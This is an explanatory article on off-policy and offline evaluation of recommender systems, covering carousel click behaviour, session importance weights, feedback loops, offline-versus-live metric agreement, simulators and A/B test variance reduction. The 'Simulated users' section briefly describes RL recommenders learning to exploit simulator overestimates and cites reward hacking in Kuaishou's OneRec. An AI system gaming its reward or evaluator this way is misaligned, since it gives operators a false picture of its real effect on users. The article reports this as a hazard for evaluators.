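Streaming services usually show several rows of titles, which people scroll down and swipe across. Kang (2026), in *From Click Modeling to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation*, points out that the usual estimators for lists assume a single list that is all in view at once. In an eye-tracking study, 87 people chose films from screens with ten rows of 15 films, with the rows in random order. Even among films that people had looked at, the click rate varied from row to row. A film's place on the page therefore affects whether people click on it even after they have looked at it.

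People didn't work through the page in one clear order either. Before clicking, they had usually looked at items in the rows above and at earlier films in the same row. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (2026) adds that they generally ignored the row headings, although earlier models were built on the assumption that people would use them to navigate. Kang knows of no method for estimating from logs how a new policy would perform on such pages. One plan is to work out which films a user probably considered and treat those as a single list, and another is to treat the page as a list of lists.

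Most estimators for lists also need the old policy to have varied its choices. According to *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026), these estimators are severely biased when the old policy always shows the same list in the same situation.

### Weights that multiply over a session

In a session, the weights from each step are multiplied together. Suppose an old policy picks one of two videos at random at each of 20 steps, while a new policy chooses without randomness. Each step where their choices match has a weight of 2, so a session that matches at every step has a weight of 2²⁰, or about one million. Only about one session in a million does so, and the others get a weight of zero.

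A smaller change only delays the problem. If the new policy picks one of the two videos 60% of the time, the weights are 1.2 and 0.8, and each step divides the effective sample size by 1.04. The effective sample size falls to 46% of the log's actual size after 20 steps and to 2% after 100. A typical daily feed on the Chinese platform that Luo and colleagues studied has 400 videos. At that length, 6.5 million logged feeds would have an effective sample size of about one.

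Per-step weighting reduces the waste by multiplying each reward only by the weights up to that point:

V̂ = (1/n) × Σ γᵗ⁻¹ × (w₁ × w₂ × … × w_t) × r_t, summed over all n sessions and all steps t

where γ is the discount factor. This assumes that people don't react to recommendations they haven't seen yet, which is safe. In the example with definite choices, the first reward now has a weight of at most 2, but the twentieth can still have a weight of one million. Analysts can keep only the last few weights if they assume that earlier recommendations no longer matter. YouTube's engineers went further when they trained their recommender, and kept only the current one.

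Another method replaces the product with a ratio of state frequencies:

w = [d(x) / d₀(x)] × [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)]

Here d(x) is the share of steps at which users would be in state x under the new policy, and d₀(x) is the share under the old one. In the 60% example, suppose the state is the last video shown. The favoured video is then the state 60% of the time instead of 50%, so no weight exceeds 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, however long the session is.

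The state has to include everything in the past that affects the user's reaction. If people tire of a topic after ten videos, a state that records only the last video won't capture this. Analysts also have to estimate how often each state would occur under a policy that nobody has run, and they can't calculate the ratio for a state that never occurred under the old policy.

Fitted value functions avoid weights altogether. A model learns Q(x, a), the total reward to expect after showing item a in state x and then following the new policy. It repeatedly moves its estimate towards

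r + γ × Σ π(a′ | x′) × Q(x′, a′), summed over all items a′

This is like Q-learning, except that it averages over the new policy's choices instead of taking the best one. The policy's estimated performance is the average value at the start of a session.

This method also needs a complete description of the user's state and a model that is accurate for choices the old policy seldom made. Small errors add up, so a model that overestimates every reward by 0.01 clicks overestimates the total by 0.01 / (1 − γ). That is 0.1 clicks when γ is 0.9, but 67 clicks when γ is 0.99985, which is roughly the value needed for a heavy user's cancellation a month later to keep half its weight.

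### The loop that the new recommender will create

All these methods estimate how a fixed policy would have done with the users and items in the log. By the time the policy launches, the users and items have changed. The users' habits partly reflect the old recommender's choices, and many of the videos or news stories may be out of date. *Deep learning for recommender systems* (Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues, 2021) describes a Netflix model that takes the current time as an input, which is always later than any time in its training data. Netflix retrains such models regularly so that they don't have to extrapolate far.

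Retraining changes the policy too. Suppose one recommender always shows proven items, which get clicks 10% of the time. Another uses a tenth of its slots for untested items, which get clicks 5% of the time. An accurate estimate of their initial click rates is 10% for the first and 9.5% for the second. But if the second finds items with a 12% click rate within a month and shows them in the rest of its slots, its average rises to 11.3%. Choosing between them by their initial click rates would therefore select the one that gets fewer clicks over the year.

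Replay can evaluate a bandit that learns as it goes only if the bandit's choices don't affect later visitors. Otherwise, the log can't show how those visitors would have behaved. The source of the training data can also matter a lot, as Kuaishou found when it trained OneRec on its own recommendations as well as the older system's.

Ordinary A/B tests share part of this problem, because the old and new recommenders usually train on pooled data from both groups. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (2023) explains that pooling is simple and gives every model more data. A company may also care more about avoiding false positives than about measuring the effect without bias.

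*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) compares two alternatives. Freezing the models during the test keeps each group's data out of the other's model, but it stops the loop the company wants to observe. Training each model only on its own group's data preserves the loop but gives each model less data, which makes the results noisier and can make the recommendations worse.

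### Offline scores and live results

Recent comparisons give little reason to trust the most common offline test, which hides some of the logged reactions and scores a model on how well it predicts them. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* compares such tests with tests that use much fuller records of what people like. It measures agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

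Across 97 versions of film recommenders on MovieLens, the ordinary test that agreed best with people's stated interest had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.29 with it for the top ten films. The two rankings put about 65% of pairs of versions in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The version that ranked first on stated interest ranked 40th on that ordinary test.

On KuaiRec, which has reactions for almost every user-video pair, agreement between the tests was worse than chance. In every design tested, τ was between −0.17 and −0.59, so the tests ranked only 20% to 42% of model pairs in the same order. Some models that did very well on the full data scored almost zero on the ordinary test. These models predict how much of a video someone would watch, whereas an ordinary test may also reward guessing which videos reached that person.

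Parajuli and colleagues suggest other reasons, such as using viewing time as a rating and the lack of time order in the data. Neither comparison included a live test, and the film judgements came from only 51 people.

Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, found much better agreement between offline and live results in a test at OTTO, a German online shop. They trained one model whose settings could give more weight to clicks or to purchases, and ran it at five settings for two weeks, showing about 5.3 million recommendations at each. They measured offline performance as the share of clicked products that the model had ranked in its top 20. When that share rose by 1%, the live click rate rose by about 0.9%, while the share of clicks that led to a purchase fell by 0.2%.

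The result shows that an offline score can guide the tuning of a single model. It is weaker evidence that the score can guide a choice between different kinds of recommender. The very small p-values come from 26.5 million observations, but the offline score took only five values, so the evidence for a general relationship is weaker than the p-values indicate.

Netflix had more trouble when it compared different kinds of model. Steck and colleagues report that deep-learning models sometimes did much better than older methods offline, but these gains sometimes disappeared, and in rare cases turned into losses, when Netflix tested the models on members. They don't say how many tests this affected. One explanation is that a more powerful model more closely fits a short-term measure, such as the number of plays, even where that measure no longer reflects lasting satisfaction. Netflix therefore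 had to improve its offline measures along with its models, over a series of live tests.

Gilotte and colleagues found at Criteo that estimators can perform poorly when each choice is a whole list, even if they correct for the old policy's choices.

Predicting the next logged item is an especially poor test of a reinforcement-learning (RL) recommender. Suppose a user watched a funny clip but would have watched five episodes of a series if the recommender had suggested it. A model that suggests the series gets no credit, although the reason to use RL is to find such choices. Meanwhile, a model can score well by copying the old recommender, without planning ahead. Because the test covers only one step from a history that the old policy produced, it also can't detect a policy that does harm over many steps, such as one that gradually narrows what a person sees.

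### Simulated users

A simulator can model how users respond to lists and sessions that no log contains, and it can simulate years of a feedback loop in an afternoon, but its results are only as good as its model of people.

*Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to compare two recommendation lists. The model receives the lists along with a user's past items and reactions, then picks the better list or declares a tie. The method assumes that people prefer lists consistent with items they liked before. That may be enough to reject poor recommenders, and the paper presents the method as a way to improve early screening before live tests. But the assumption favours recommenders that offer more of what the user already liked, so the model may undervalue exploration.

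Simulator errors do more harm when engineers search for the policy with the highest score. If 1,000 policies are equally good and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 2%, the one with the highest score will look about 6.5% better than it is. RL searches through far more policies than that, and it can learn to produce the situations in which the simulator overestimates results.

In Carroll and colleagues' experiment, the score estimated with a learned model of users was more than twice the true score for the most harmful recommender but nearly correct for the safer one. OneRec's slight reward hacking at Kuaishou is a similar problem.

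### Small live tests

A live test needs no model of how people read a page or move through a session, and a company can limit the risk by keeping the test small. The difficulty is noise. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* points out that much of this noise comes from visits on which the two recommenders would have made the same choice, which reveal nothing about the difference between them. The paper treats the whole test as one log from a mixture of the two policies and gives each reaction the weight

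w = [π_A(a | x) − π_B(a | x)] / π_mix(a | x)

where π_mix is the mixture's probability of showing the item. When both recommenders would show the same item with the same probability, the weight is zero.

Suppose two recommenders make the same choice on 70% of visits, and 5% of visits lead to a click. With 100,000 visits split evenly between them, accounting for this overlap reduces the standard error of the difference from about 0.14 percentage points to 0.08. An ordinary test would need more than three times as many visits to be as precise. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) reports similar savings for recommenders that overlap. Its method gives the same result as an ordinary test when the recommenders have nothing useful in common.

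Whole pages match less often than single items, so the saving shrinks unless analysts assume they can treat each position separately. Sessions cause a further problem because earlier recommendations can change users. Once the two groups have received different recommendations, they may respond differently on a later visit even if both recommenders agree. Giving that visit a weight of zero would hide the long-term effect that an RL recommender is meant to have.

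### A permanent share of random traffic

A service can also keep randomising about 1% of its slots and use users' reactions to check its other methods. The data stays up to date as users and catalogues change, and it includes items that the current recommender would not have chosen. It can show whether a reward model or simulator correctly predicts reactions to single items, at least on average and for the items in the pool.

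The best evidence that random data can predict live results is YouTube's comparison of data from random pairs of videos with the results of past A/B tests. Netflix also trains on videos that members found through search, which gives it some additional data without randomisation. Steck and colleagues consider this effective, but say it is hard to measure how far it breaks the feedback loop.

Random slots reveal much less about whole pages than about single videos. A random video in a normal list shows how people react to it beside the old recommender's choices, but a new recommender would surround it with different videos. Filling entire pages at random removes the old recommender's influence, but almost none of those pages will resemble one the new recommender would build.

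The same limit applies to sessions. If 1% of slots are random, two consecutive slots are both random only once in 10,000. The data can show how one random video affects the rest of a session when the old recommender picks everything that follows, but not the effect of a sequence that a new recommender plans.

A company would have to let the new feedback loop run to observe it. The company could give each recommender its own users and train it only on their reactions for several months. Ideally, it would also divide the catalogue, as Google's researchers did to measure the value of exploration. A small random sample within each group would then show whether each recommender's predictions still matched what its users liked, including items it had stopped showing them.
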